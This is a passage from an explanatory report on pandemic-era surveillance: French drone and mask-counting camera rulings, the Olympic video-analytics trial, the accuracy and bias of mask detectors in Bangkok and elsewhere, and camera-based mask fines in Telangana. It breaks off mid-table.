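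The same two groups and other opponents challenged the decree. The Conseil d'État's *Décision du 30 décembre 2024* (2024) rejected all their arguments. It quotes the law at length, so readers can compare the new rules with what the police told the court in 2020.

| | Police note of May 2020 | Law of January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding gatherings that broke health rules | Six purposes, including gatherings that risk serious disorder, terrorism, border surveillance and rescues |
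| Approval | The police's own instructions | A written decision by the prefect, the state's local representative, for a limited area and period |
| Height and zoom | 80 to 100 m, no zoom | No limits in the provisions quoted |
| Recording | None | Allowed, usually with deletion within seven days |

The law therefore permits some things that the police had assured the court they were not doing, but it also sets conditions that did not exist in 2020. Drones may not record sound, and police may not run facial recognition on the images, either on board or afterwards. An authorisation to use drones at a gathering lasts only as long as the gathering. The Constitutional Council added a requirement that the prefect first check that no less intrusive method is available, or that such a method would seriously endanger officers. This check is probably weakest in Paris, where the prefect of police authorises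 drones flown by the prefect's own force.

Enforcing health rules is not among the six purposes. In a future epidemic, a prefect could try to rely on the purpose that covers gatherings, but it applies only to gatherings likely to cause serious disorder, and a picnic that exceeds a limit on numbers would rarely qualify. Drones may now be harder to authorise for enforcing health rules, the use that started the litigation, than for use at protests.

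The lawsuits came too late to affect the first lockdown, which had ended a week before the order, but they left the police without a legal basis for drone patrols during the later ones. They also delayed lawful use of police drones in general by almost three years, from May 2020 until the state legalised it in April 2023. The government might have wanted a drone law anyway, since the police were using drones at protests before the pandemic. But throughout 2020 the ministry insisted that the flights involved no personal data and so needed no special rules. If the courts had agreed, it probably would not have accepted limits on purpose, area and duration so soon.

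### Challenges to individual flights in 2025 and 2026

The CNIL's summary of the rules, *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)* (June 2025), lists the same articles as the law in force. Every deployment now needs a written decision, which opponents can challenge, and some challenges succeeded in 2026.

In September a judge in Grenoble suspended an authorisation for gendarmes in Haute-Savoie to film rescues and searches for missing people with drones, according to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble's *Secours aux personnes, le tribunal administratif suspend l'utilisation des drones*. The association Vigie Liberté had challenged the authorisation, and the judge found it disproportionate, according to Boero's *Les drones de la gendarmerie interdits de vol en Haute-Savoie* (2026). Rescue is one of the six permitted purposes and few people object to it, so the decision shows that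 a good purpose does not excuse an overly broad authorisation. Robert-Motta's *Non, le tribunal administratif de Grenoble n'a pas interdit les drones* (2026) points out that the decision was not a general ban on rescue drones.

A month later, prefects authorised drones during a wave of protests by secondary school pupils. Sweet FM's *Blocus des lycées* reports one decision for schools around Caen, and Magnum la radio's *Mobilisation lycéenne* reports another for Nancy and three neighbouring towns. *Drones autour des lycées de Montpellier* (Barascud, 2026) describes in detail a dispute in Montpellier that shows how closely judges examine these decisions.

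On 6 October the prefect allowed drones within 500 m of eleven schools, from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., until 16 October. Eleven circles of that radius cover up to 8.6 square kilometres. A judge suspended the decision on 9 October because the attached aerial photos were too poor to show the zones' boundaries, which made it impossible to assess whether the surveillance was proportionate.

Three days later the prefect issued a new decision covering seven schools over four days, with a clearer map for each school. A pupil's parent also challenged this decision, arguing among other things that the police had not shown that less intrusive methods were unavailable. Officers on the ground had made 13 of the 19 arrests on 8 October in front of the schools. The judge gave more weight to the prefecture's evidence of disorder, which included 127 arrests and six injured officers since 29 September, fireworks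 fired at a school with staff inside, and a pupil hit on the head by a stone. The judge also noted that fixed cameras did not cover the whole area, and upheld the decision on 14 October.

The prefect therefore had to reduce the area and duration of the flights, but drones could film around the seven schools for up to 44 hours over the four days. The parent announced an appeal to the Conseil d'État. The authorisation expired two days after the judge's ruling.

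## Cameras that counted masks on French public transport

In May 2020, while French judges were considering the police drones, the Paris metro began testing cameras that estimated what share of passengers at one station wore masks. The cameras did not identify, warn or fine anyone. The CNIL still objected, and the government had to issue a decree before transport operators could count masks this way.

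### The trials in Paris and Cannes

Masks became compulsory on French public transport on 11 May 2020, as the first lockdown ended. The RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, planned a three-month trial of mask-counting cameras at Châtelet-Les Halles, a station with about 33 million passengers in a normal year, according to Bloomberg's *Paris Tests Face-Mask Recognition Software on Metro Riders* (2020). Leloup (2020) reported in *La RATP va tester des caméras « intelligentes »* that the trial would start with six cameras and later use twelve. The French company Datakalab supplied the software and already had a similar system in Cannes. The Batch, an AI newsletter, mentions cameras on buses and in public markets there.

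Datakalab had trained the software to tell masked faces from unmasked ones. It ran inside the camera and analysed the images in working memory, so no picture left the device. It produced a total every 15 minutes, and a dashboard showed staff what proportion of passengers seemed to be wearing masks. Xavier Fischer, Datakalab's chief executive, said that someone who stole a camera would find nothing on it. The station handles 33 million passengers a year, or about 940 in an average quarter of an hour. Nobody can tell from a figure of 91% for a group that size whether a particular passenger wore a mask, though the groups were smaller at night and in the weeks after lockdown.

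The RATP said it would not use the system to fine anyone. The software therefore performed only the first step of enforcement, detecting a possible breach. A low figure could still have consequences for passengers, since Bloomberg suggested that such software might supplement the enforcement agents in stations. Datakalab also sold more intrusive systems, and passengers at Châtelet had to trust that the cameras there detected only masks. According to The Batch, the company's cameras for shops recorded customers' age and gender, how long they stayed in an area and whether they were smiling.

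### Why passengers could not object

The CNIL's first reaction was mixed. It told a French news site that the planned anonymisation offered privacy safeguards, but Bloomberg reported the regulator's concern that someone might be able to reconstruct passengers' identities. On 17 June 2020 the CNIL published a warning about smart cameras and thermal cameras in general. The Star's *French watchdog warns against Covid-19 smart surveillance* (2020) summarised the CNIL's view that the technology was well intended but risked undermining democracy and fell short of European data protection law.

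The main legal obstacle was the right to object. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people refuse certain uses of their personal data. Two lawyers, Ramel and Conerardy (2021), explain in *Le cadre juridique des dispositifs détectant le port du masque* that passengers at Châtelet had to object by moving their heads in a particular way in front of the camera. They criticise this method because it required a deliberate act from each objector.

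A more basic difficulty was that the camera had to film and analyse a passenger's face before the software could detect the gesture. Because the software did not recognise passengers from one camera to the next, they would have to repeat the gesture at each one. To avoid this, the operator would have had to add facial recognition, storing the face of each passenger who objected and searching for it later. An operator can instead offer a route without cameras. RATP gives this as its solution for a trial that measured crowding on a metro platform in *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL* (2022), but admits that the right to object becomes hard to manage when cameras are in general use.

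Objections can also distort the count. Suppose 900 of 1,000 passengers wear masks and 50 passengers object, 30 of them unmasked. The software then counts 880 masks among 950 people and reports 92.6% instead of 90%. People without masks have more reason to object, so objections would probably tend to raise the reported rate.

In its review of the pandemic, the CNIL repeated its June conclusion that the authorities need a specific legal text whenever people cannot effectively exercise the right to object, as is often the case in public places, and that no such text existed for smart cameras. Use of the cameras stopped after the warning, according to Genzwurker-Kastner (2021) in *Transports publics*. The trial was then less than halfway through its planned three months. None of these accounts describes a leaked or misused image, so the trial seems to have ended because it had no legal basis.

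Fischer had defended the system by saying, "We don't collect data, we don't store it." Ramel and Conerardy reject this kind of argument, which they say some suppliers used to persuade transport authorities that the GDPR did not apply. In their view, capturing a recognisable face already counts as processing personal data, as the Conseil d'État had held for live drone video.

### The CNIL's opinion and the decree

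The transport ministry drafted a decree to supply the missing legal text and asked the CNIL for an opinion. CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020) sets out what the ministry proposed. Operators would add software to their existing security cameras, within these limits:

- They could use the results only to estimate how many passengers complied and to adapt the information they gave the public.
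- Nobody would use the system to prosecute passengers without masks.
- Where average compliance was too low, operators could play standard announcements that did not single anyone out.
- They could reassign information staff, but the system was not meant for sending enforcement officers to the spot immediately.
- Passengers would have no right to object.
- The decree would expire after a year, and operators could use the cameras only while masks were compulsory.

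The CNIL accepted the purpose as legitimate but called the removal of the right to object relatively unprecedented. The GDPR allows a state to restrict this right for an important public interest, including public health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and the legal text contains certain safeguards. The CNIL asked for the decree to state that software would do the counting automatically and to require operators to tell passengers that they could not object. It considered telling passengers especially important because they could not exercise their other rights either. For example, an operator that deletes the images almost immediately cannot show them to a passenger who asks.

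The government issued the decree on 10 March 2021. Genzwurker-Kastner explains that it covered only fixed cameras and that operators could not store the images or pass them to third parties.

The ban on immediate dispatch did not stop operators from using the counts to plan later inspections. If the mask count on one platform is low every Monday at 8 a.m., the operator learns where inspectors would find the most unmasked passengers the following Monday. Ramel and Conerardy argue that an operator may not describe a system as statistical and also use it to guide inspections. Inspections are not forbidden, but the operator has to declare them as a purpose. Using the counts to plan inspections would therefore have been function creep under a decree that allowed only statistics and public information. It would also have been hard to prove, because a manager who has seen the figures cannot easily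 ignore them when planning patrols.

It is unclear whether any operator used the decree. A month after it was issued, Maxwell (2021), in *Vidéo intelligente dans les trains, bus et métros*, referred to the system as already deployed. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation of the cameras used for the Olympics, mentions systems introduced by decree during the pandemic to make people wear masks. Neither passage names an operator or gives a result. The CNIL had recommended regular, documented evaluations of how the cameras affected the overall health strategy, but none seems to have been made public.

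### Whether operators needed cameras

To be proportionate, the cameras had to achieve something that a less intrusive method could not. Ramel and Conerardy suggest that bus drivers could count masks, and that free masks at the entrance would do more for public health than counting people without them.

A manual count would have been accurate enough for most purposes. If an observer counts 1,000 passengers and finds that 90% wear masks, the margin of error from sampling is

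1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points either way. This assumes that the observer picks passengers without favouring either group and judges every face correctly, but software makes errors too.

Unlike human observers, cameras could cover many stations all day. That would help an operator decide where to send a few information staff. It would be much less useful for announcements, which cost so little that an operator could play them in every station without counting masks first.

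Maxwell, a specialist in digital law at Télécom Paris, points out that a system has to be effective, and not just a gadget, to pass the legal test of necessity. An evaluation could have compared mask-wearing rates at stations that adjusted their announcements to the counts with rates at stations that played the same announcements all day. Without one, the case for the cameras depended on the assumption that better figures would lead to more people wearing masks.

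### The operators' case for looser rules

In March 2022 the RATP asked the CNIL to relax its draft position on smart cameras. The draft said that a system generally stops being statistical if the operator reacts to the results in real time, and gave the contrasting example of a shopping centre that waits a week before adapting its advertisements. The RATP's best argument was that metro passengers only pass through, so the people who read a screen showing how crowded a train is are not the people the camera counted a few minutes earlier. That would also apply to mask counts, because most passengers leave a platform within 15 minutes.

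The RATP also argued that operators could not wait for a new law or decree each time they wanted to try something. It considered the existing law on cameras sufficient for security uses, because the software would only sort video that operators could already legally film, and a person would look at the result. But this sorting lets an operator monitor more. The Comité d'évaluation reports that the national railway, the SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Most passengers on camera therefore go unobserved. Software can analyse every image, so passengers can no longer expect to be ignored.

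By then the RATP wanted to detect fights and thefts, and to find and follow the owners of abandoned luggage. It called these projects urgent because of the 2024 Olympics. In its final position that July, the CNIL maintained that French law did not authorise public authorities to use such cameras to detect and prosecute offences, as ActuIA reported. It wanted Parliament to decide whether to allow them, after a public debate, instead of leaving the matter to local initiatives.

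The RATP has since looked at less intrusive equipment for collecting statistics. CNIL (2025) advised it on a project with time-of-flight sensors, which measure the distance to objects by timing reflected light. CNIL said that whether the data are anonymous depends on how the operator uses the sensors.

### The Olympic experiment

A law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse security video in real time until 31 March 2025. Operators could use it only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the transport serving them. The law banned facial recognition, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution. The right to object did not apply under this law either.

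The software detected eight kinds of event, such as abandoned objects, fires and people in forbidden areas. It alerted an operator and showed which camera to check, but did not mark the person or object that had triggered the alert, so the operator had to find the cause and decide what to do. The alerts went to people who could send officers at once, an arrangement the ministry had ruled out for the mask cameras.

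By the end of 2024, the police, the RATP, the SNCF and the city of Cannes had used the software at about 30 events and 70 places, with about 800 cameras. The state had committed about 886,000 euros by early January 2025. The Comité d'évaluation, which included members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the users, found large differences between tasks.

| What the software looked for | Quality of detection | Usefulness to operators |
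|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles in a forbidden area, or moving the wrong way | Generally satisfactory | Greatest |
| Too many people in one place | Generally satisfactory | Limited so far |
| Crowd movements | Uncertain | Limited so far |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Limited so far |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

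Detection of firearms was also uneven. The software worked best when an engineer could define the event in advance by drawing a zone on the image or setting a threshold for the number of people. An abandoned bag is harder to detect because it may look the same as a bag whose owner is standing next to it.

The committee could measure false alerts better than missed events. Operators can check each alert and count the false ones, which gives the precision. Calculating the sensitivity also requires finding the events that the software missed, by watching the video from hundreds of cameras. Whether an alert was false was sometimes debatable. The results also depended heavily on how carefully the operators and the supplier had adjusted the software for each camera, and operators had only about four months to do this before the Games.

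The alerts led to few interventions. The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events because so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were already present. The committee rated its practical value as limited but real.

### Whether people got used to it

In its 2020 opinion, the CNIL warned of a real risk that even temporary mask cameras would make people feel watched everywhere and get them used to intrusive technology, which would lead to more surveillance. Maxwell compared this to a ratchet, since each new system may pass the proportionality test by itself while nobody examines the combined effect.

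Some of what followed fits this prediction. The RATP and Cannes, which both tried mask counting in 2020, took part in the Olympic experiment, and Cannes was the only municipality to do so. In four years they went from calculating a percentage to sending live alerts. The rules for the Games again removed the right to object, a step the CNIL had found unusual in 2020. The technique is also much the same. CNIL (2024) lists counting people, detecting abandoned luggage and checking for masks together as examples of what such cameras can do.

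But the pandemic probably did not cause the Olympic law. The SNCF had already obtained the CNIL's approval in 2019 to test software that follows people through video. Officials justified the law by the size of the Games and the security problems at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, reasons they would have had without the mask cameras. Parliament also allowed much less than the RATP had asked for, omitting the detection of fights, thefts and the owners of abandoned luggage.

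There is also no good evidence about whether the public got used to the cameras. The committee received very little feedback from the public and found that people had not been told enough about the experiment, so passengers who did not complain may have got used to the software or may never have heard of it.

The committee concluded that the experiment, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties. France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) was more worried. Its *Surveillance vidéo de l'espace public* (2024) described the experiment as the continuation of a political project to monitor public space. The commission also warned that people tend to follow a computer's alerts, so an operator who is supposed to check the software may end up carrying out its suggestions.

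The committee had indications that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems outside the experiment. In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six municipalities formal notice to correct breaches in their use of BriefCam, a program for analysing recorded video.

The committee left politicians to decide whether to abandon the experiment, extend it or make it permanent. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down a first extension because it was not closely enough related to the transport security bill to which Parliament had added it. The government then proposed an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, although the committee had found the software least useful during the Games.

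## How accurately cameras detect masks

Nobody seems to have published error rates for the mask-counting cameras in Paris and Cannes, but a much larger project in Bangkok did publish some. *Investigating public behavior with artificial intelligence-assisted detection of face mask wearing* (Seresirikachorn, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2023) describes AiMASK, a program that Thai officials and Thammasat University developed to estimate how many people in the city wore masks properly. It analysed recordings from the city's security cameras, and the project posted the resulting statistics on a website every day.

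### AiMASK in Bangkok

AiMASK combined three existing pieces of software:

1. OpenPose finds the people in an image and marks up to 135 points on each person's body, hands, feet and face.
2. Norfair tracks each person from one image to the next. It predicts where the points will move and matches its predictions to the points that OpenPose finds.
3. MobileNetV3, a small neural network, classifies each person as protected or unprotected.

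A person counted as protected only if the mask covered the mouth, nose and chin. Everyone else counted as unprotected, whether they wore a mask under the nose or no mask. Staff then sorted the unprotected group by hand into people wearing masks incorrectly and people without masks. They also sorted or discarded images that the program could not grade.

The program ran for 90 days, from 23 January to 22 April 2021. It used recordings from 32 districts, made between 7 and 8 a.m. and between 5 and 6 p.m. at markets, shopping centres, bus stops, footbridges and other public places. It counted 1,124,524 people, though it could count the same commuter many times. Of these, 95.98% wore masks correctly, 2.06% wore them incorrectly and 1.96% wore none.

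### Checking the program against people

AiMASK was right 97.83% of the time in a first test on 1,756 images from the same collection as its training images. The team then took new recordings from all 32 districts and compared the program's classifications of 3,000 people with those of human graders, and accuracy fell to 91%.

| Human graders' verdict | Flagged by AiMASK | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
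| Unprotected (1,435 people) | 1,348 | 87 |
| Correctly masked (1,565 people) | 174 | 1,391 |

The sensitivity was therefore about 94% and the specificity about 89%, so the program wrongly flagged about one in nine people who wore their masks correctly. The paper concludes that AiMASK was as effective as human graders, but the test could not show this because it counted the graders' judgments as always correct. A fairer comparison would also have measured how often two graders disagreed about the same face.

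The error rates are hard to reconcile with the city-wide result. A program that flags 11% of correctly masked people would flag about 11% of passers-by even if everyone in Bangkok complied, yet the study reports only 4.02% as unprotected. Seresirikachorn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the staff who sorted the flagged images removed many false ones. The test images may also have been unusually difficult, since nearly half the people in them were unprotected and they were therefore not a typical sample of the street. If the staff removed false flags, the 4.02% reflects the combined work of the program and its human reviewers, and is weak evidence of how well the program would perform alone.

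This uncertainty affects the study's comparisons between times of day and between districts. The unprotected share was 3.27% in the morning and 3.74% in the evening, a gap that slightly more errors in late-afternoon light could produce. In Yannawa district, it was 19.4%, about twice the next highest district's figure. People there may have been careless, or a camera may have had a poor view, but the study gives no error rates for individual cameras.

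The unprotected share peaked at 8.38% on 14 March, the day officials announced an outbreak in the Bang Khae district, and fell to 4.74% the next day. But 14 March was a Sunday, and the share was on average 1.75 percentage points lower on Mondays than on Sundays, so the day of the week may explain about half of the drop.

### Why photographs are easier than streets

Researchers who tested mask detection on collections of photographs often reported much better results. Aydemir, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Deep Feature Generation for Appropriate Face Mask Use Detection*, reached 100% accuracy in telling masked faces from bare ones. They had removed a few low-quality pictures by eye, and for this test they also left out 529 pictures of badly worn masks. Accuracy was 97.49% when they counted those as breaches, and 95.95% when the software had to tell all three groups apart. Just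 over half of the unprotected people in Bangkok were wearing a mask badly, so a test without such people leaves out about half of those a camera should flag. The collection could also contain several pictures of one person, so some of the people in the test pictures may also have been in the training pictures.

Campos, Melin and Sánchez (2023), in *Multiclass Mask Classification with a New Convolutional Neural Model*, reported 99.69% accuracy on MaskedFace-Net, a collection of portraits with digitally added masks. Shield (2023) points out in *Masked Faces in Context (MASON) for Masked Face Detection and Classification* that every mask in the collection is the same blue surgical model, and that some cover hands or microphones that were in front of the face. A classifier that Shield trained on MaskedFace-Net was right only 69% of the time on real photographs, and it classed 38% of properly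 masked faces as unmasked. Campos and colleagues built a different classifier, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests that accuracy on digitally added masks is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones.

Shield also trained the same type of classifier on real photographs from the pandemic, and compared the two under different conditions.

| Accuracy on real photographs | Trained on drawn masks | Trained on real photographs |
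|---|---|---|
| All faces | 69% | 90% |
| Smallest faces, under about 37 by 37 pixels | 71% | 82% |
| Largest faces | 72% | 94% |
| Facing forward | 75% | 95% |
| Facing sideways | 61% | 94% |
| Looking down | 52% | 93% |
| Behind a face shield | 57% | 90% |

Realistic training pictures helped a great deal, although Shield gathered both the training and the test photographs, which probably favours the second classifier. That classifier was 90% accurate overall and wrongly flagged only 2% of properly masked faces, but it missed 30% of faces that were not properly masked.

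These tests used images already cropped to the face. A street camera has to find each face first, and its software cannot flag a bare face it misses. Shield's best face-detection program found 82% of faces looking forward and 66% of those turned sideways.

Street footage contains many of these difficulties at once. People look down at their phones, and a camera mounted high up may not capture the chin, which AiMASK's definition required the mask to cover. Distant faces occupy few pixels. Light can change a face so much that Barack Obama appears with different skin tones in two pictures from *WIDER-FAIR*, a collection of photographs for testing face detection (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026).

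Shield notes that MAFA, a widely used image collection from 2017, labels any object that hides the face as a mask, including a hand or a fan. Software trained on those labels may accept a hand over the mouth. One of the classifiers in Shield's study mistook a headscarf for a mask. A mask worn under the nose is hard to distinguish from a correctly worn one because the two differ only in a small part of the face, which may be a few pixels high in street footage.

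### Why alerts get worse as people comply

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if nearly everyone wears a mask. Let p be the share of people without one. Then

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose the software correctly classifies 95% of unmasked people and 95% of masked people, and that 10,000 people walk past the camera. If 2% of them are unmasked, the software flags 190 of those 200 people. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 people wearing masks. Only 28% of the 680 people it flags are unmasked.

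| Share without a mask | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 4% | 380 | 480 | 44% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The number of false flags rises only slightly from the top of the table to the bottom, but precision falls sharply because there are far fewer real breaches to find. A system that works well in the first week of a mask rule could therefore produce mostly false alerts a month later, because people have got used to wearing masks.

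AiMASK's measured error rates show the same effect. In the test, where almost half the people were unprotected, 89% of its flags were correct. In a crowd where 4% are unprotected, the same error rates would give about 376 correct flags and 1,067 false ones per 10,000 people, so 26% of its flags would be correct.

Making the software more sensitive would hardly help. If 2% of people were unmasked, a detector that caught every bare face but still had a specificity of 95% would reach a precision of 29%. A detector with the original sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8% to reach 90% precision, well above what AiMASK achieved on the street.

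False flags also distort a count, but an operator can correct for that. In the 2% example the software flags 680 people, or 6.8% of the crowd, more than three times the true share. If the operator knows both error rates, it can recover the true figure:

(0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02

This calculation works for statistics such as those the Paris metro wanted. It does not help an inspector, because it gives the number of people wrongly flagged but does not identify them. Unless somebody checked all 680 pictures, a loudspeaker would ask 490 people who were already wearing masks to put one on.

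At 95% specificity, someone who always wears a mask and passes the camera 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain people. A person with an unusual mask or a face that the software reads poorly might get flagged nearly every day, while most other passengers never would.

### Errors by sex, age and skin colour

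There was good reason to suspect that mask detectors would make more errors about some groups than others. *Bias-Aware Face Mask Detection Dataset* (Kantarcı, Ofli and colleagues, 2022) reports that many early developers combined MAFA, a collection of mostly Asian faces with masks, with WIDER, a collection of mostly white faces without them. Software trained on both could learn to associate masks with ethnicity.

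Kantarcı and colleagues collected more varied pictures from Twitter, covering 56 countries. On these pictures, two detectors scored 13 and 14 percentage points lower when trained on the older combination than when trained on the new collection. The score covers both finding a face and classifying it. The older training pictures were too narrow, but ethnicity may not be the only cause of the gap, since the new pictures also had more varied masks. The paper does not report error rates for each ethnic group.

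Zullich and Santacatterina tested this more directly in *Assessing Fairness in Open-Source Face Mask Detection Algorithms*. They found more than 150 publications on mask detection but only six programs they could download and run. They tested these on 695 faces from the Twitter collection, which they labelled by sex and skin colour, and on 10,954 photographs of unmasked people labelled by sex, race and age. The table gives the results by skin colour for the four programs that detected at least half of the Twitter faces.

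| Program | Faces found | Dark-skinned people with masks read as unmasked | Light-skinned people with masks read as unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMD | 51% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Maskd | 59% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| MOXA | 84% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| RHF | 95% | 25.8% | 12.9% |

Only RHF had a significant difference, and it was large. For every 1,000 people wearing masks whose faces it found, it would wrongly flag about 258 if they had dark skin and 129 if they had light skin. RHF also failed to find 24% of Black faces in the unmasked photographs, compared with about 14% of the others, so as an enforcement tool it would miss more Black people without masks.

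General unreliability was a more widespread problem than bias. A fifth program, MYTR, found only 15% of the Twitter faces, and in the other collection it recognised only 22% of bare faces as bare. The sixth found hardly any faces. Zullich and Santacatterina therefore recommend human supervision for all such programs. The Twitter sample is weaker evidence about missed breaches, because no program found more than 138 unmasked faces in it.

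Differences by sex were mostly small. Only MYTR differed significantly between masked men and women, and that result is based on 50 faces. Age had a clearer effect on RHF, which found the faces of 93% of children under three but only 79% of people in their sixties. Shield's classifier trained on real photographs was also somewhat less accurate for older people, at 93% compared with 96% for children.

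A better-known test from 2020 looked at general image-labelling services, which return words describing a picture. Ilinca Barsan, a data scientist at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson, gave services from Google, Microsoft and IBM 265 pictures of masked men and 265 of masked women. Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias* reports these results:

- Google's service labelled the mask as duct tape in 28% of the pictures of women and 15% of those of men.
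- Microsoft's called it a fashion accessory for 40% of the women and 13% of the men.
- IBM's recognised a mask on 5% of the women and 12% of the men. In 23% of the pictures of women it saw a gag, and in another 23% a restraint or chains.

*Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* (Wiggers, 2020) reports Barsan's suggestion that the software had picked up sexist patterns from its sources. The difference between men and women is worrying, but these services were not built to check masks. Their labels came from a large vocabulary, while a mask detector has only two or three possible answers, so their low scores do not show how often a mask detector would be wrong.

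*Fairness on Synthetic Visual and Thermal Mask Images* (Lai, Yanushkevich and Shmerko, 2022) offers little evidence about whether thermal cameras, which might seem to avoid problems with skin colour and light, would detect masks more fairly than ordinary cameras. The study compared thermal and ordinary pictures by age, gender and ethnicity, but it tested how well software identified masked people, not how well it detected masks. A simpler program recognised masked men slightly more often than women in ordinary pictures (56% and 52%), and women more often than men in thermal ones (72% and 66%). A larger program eliminated nearly all errors. The study included only 80 people, three of them in the smallest ethnic group, and the masks were added digitally.

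Face detection, the step before classifying the mask, still works less well on Black faces in 2026. Moussi and colleagues found a notable gap when they trained a common detector on their collection of pictures. Leaving Black people out of the training pictures increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. One person assigned all the ethnic labels by appearance, so some may be wrong.

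The public cannot check whether the systems in use had such biases. AiMASK's published error rates are not broken down by sex, age or skin tone, so its specificity could be much lower for some groups than the 89% average. There seem to be no public error rates at all for the cameras in Paris and Cannes.

### Monitoring in hospitals since the pandemic

Recent work has moved to hospitals, where staff still have to wear masks, gloves and gowns for some tasks. *Real-Time Personal Protective Equipment (PPE) Compliance and Clinical Tool Monitoring* (Gupta, Gairaboni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects a camera to Google's Gemini, a generative AI model. A hospital can type a rule in ordinary language or upload its rulebook, and the system checks the video against it without being retrained. The paper reports 91% sensitivity and no false positives in 168 trials with mannequins.

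The paper's discussion presents those figures as measures of how well the system detects violations, but its tables count an item that is present as the positive result. In all seven errors, the system reported an item missing when it was there. If violations are counted as the positive result instead, sensitivity is 100%, because the system caught all 90 violations, and specificity is 91%, because it wrongly flagged 7 of 78 compliant mannequins.

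All seven errors involved sticking plasters, sometimes together with a syringe. The system made no mistakes about masks, but only 24 trials tested them, half with the mask on. With only 12 trials on masked mannequins, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Two errors involved black mannequins and five involved white ones, too few to compare skin tones. Because the trials used mannequins, they also didn't test how the system handles people who turn away or pull a mask down to speak.

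McLuckey, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions*, had the narrower aim of detecting when staff came within a foot of a patient's bed. Under some hospital policies, staff need gloves and a gown only inside this zone. The study used a ceiling camera in an intensive care room at a working hospital. The software located points such as the head, wrists and ankles and recorded an entry when one of them crossed the boundary. Compared with a human observer, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 84%, down from a specificity of 95% in a simulated room.

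The camera did not check masks, gloves or gowns. McLuckey and colleagues plan to add gloves and gowns next and consider this very achievable. Errors about whether someone entered the zone would then matter more. A nurse who stays outside the zone may not need gloves, but if the software wrongly recorded an entry, it would report the nurse for breaking the rule even if it detected gloves perfectly.

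## Mask cases and facial recognition in Telangana

Police in the south Indian state of Telangana used camera software to find individual people without masks and charge them, whereas similar software in Paris and Bangkok produced statistics. They announced the system on 8 May 2020 and registered 45,390 mask cases by the end of that month, but at most about a quarter of these could have come from cameras.

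### From the camera to the court

Telangana's government had just made masks compulsory in public, with a fine of 1,000 rupees (about 13 US dollars) for each violation (The News Minute, *Masks made compulsory in Telangana, violators to be fined Rs 1,000*). The police planned to run the software on about 335 street cameras (The News Minute, *Telangana police to use AI-based system to check face masks norm violations*). All of the cameras were in the state capital, Hyderabad, and its suburbs, an area split among the Hyderabad, Cyberabad and Rachakonda police commissionerates.

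ThePrint's *Geo-mapping, CCTV cameras, AI* and Deccan Chronicle's *AI* describe how a case was meant to proceed:

1. Software analysed live video and outlined in red anyone who seemed to have no mask.
2. It sent an alert with the location to a police control room.
3. The control room passed the alert to a patrol, which went to find the person.
4. The police registered a "petty case" online under Section 51(b) of the Disaster Management Act, which punishes people who refuse to comply with official directions.
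5. They filed a charge sheet with a photograph of the person.
6. A court set the fine.

Only the first two steps were automatic. The patrol could let someone go if the software had made a mistake, and mistakes were likely. A senior officer told Deccan Chronicle that engineers were still teaching the software to recognise towels, handkerchiefs and patterned masks. The police later claimed that 95% of the city's residents wore masks outdoors. If that was true, a detector with the error rates measured in Bangkok would have been wrong about roughly 70% of the people it flagged.

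By July 2020, some mask cases involved fewer steps. Coda Story interviewed a teacher, under the pseudonym Imran, who received a fine by post with a photo from a junction camera showing him on his motorbike. He wasn't wearing a helmet either, but the fine was for the missing mask. The fine was about 11% of his $120 monthly income.

The police did not need to recognise Imran's face because they could trace him through his number plate. In January 2022, an officer told The Hindu that the police sent mask fines to vehicle owners, as they did for traffic offences. Someone who had lent a motorbike to a friend could therefore get the friend's fine. A patrol that stopped the rider would have avoided this mistake and heard any excuse. Owners could pay online, so most of these pictures probably never reached a court.

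### The Physical Distancing Index

On 27 May 2020 the police launched a second program, the "Physical Distancing Index", in the same three commissionerates. According to The Hindu's *Tech way to check violations*, the program analysed video from 300 cameras and drew red rectangles around people less than one metre apart. Control room staff passed the location to the local police station, whose officers went to ask people to move apart.

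The police promised not to register cases against anyone found this way, so errors mattered much less than in the mask system. Srinath Reddy, a deputy superintendent in the police's technology unit, told ThePrint that the intention was to spread awareness and not to target people.

No values of the index seem to have been published, so it's unclear whether crowding fell. The police punished people for standing too close together later in the pandemic. In May 2021 they reported 22,560 distancing cases to the state's High Court, according to The News Minute. Officers on the street may have started all of these, so the figure does not prove that the police broke their promise about the cameras.

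### How many cases began with a camera

The 45,390 mask cases for 8 to 31 May 2020 came from both cameras and officers on the street. ThePrint gives the numbers by area, which sets an upper limit on how many came from cameras.

| Area | Mask cases, 8–31 May 2020 | Did the camera plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad commissionerate | 8,242 | Yes |
| Cyberabad commissionerate | 1,571 | Yes |
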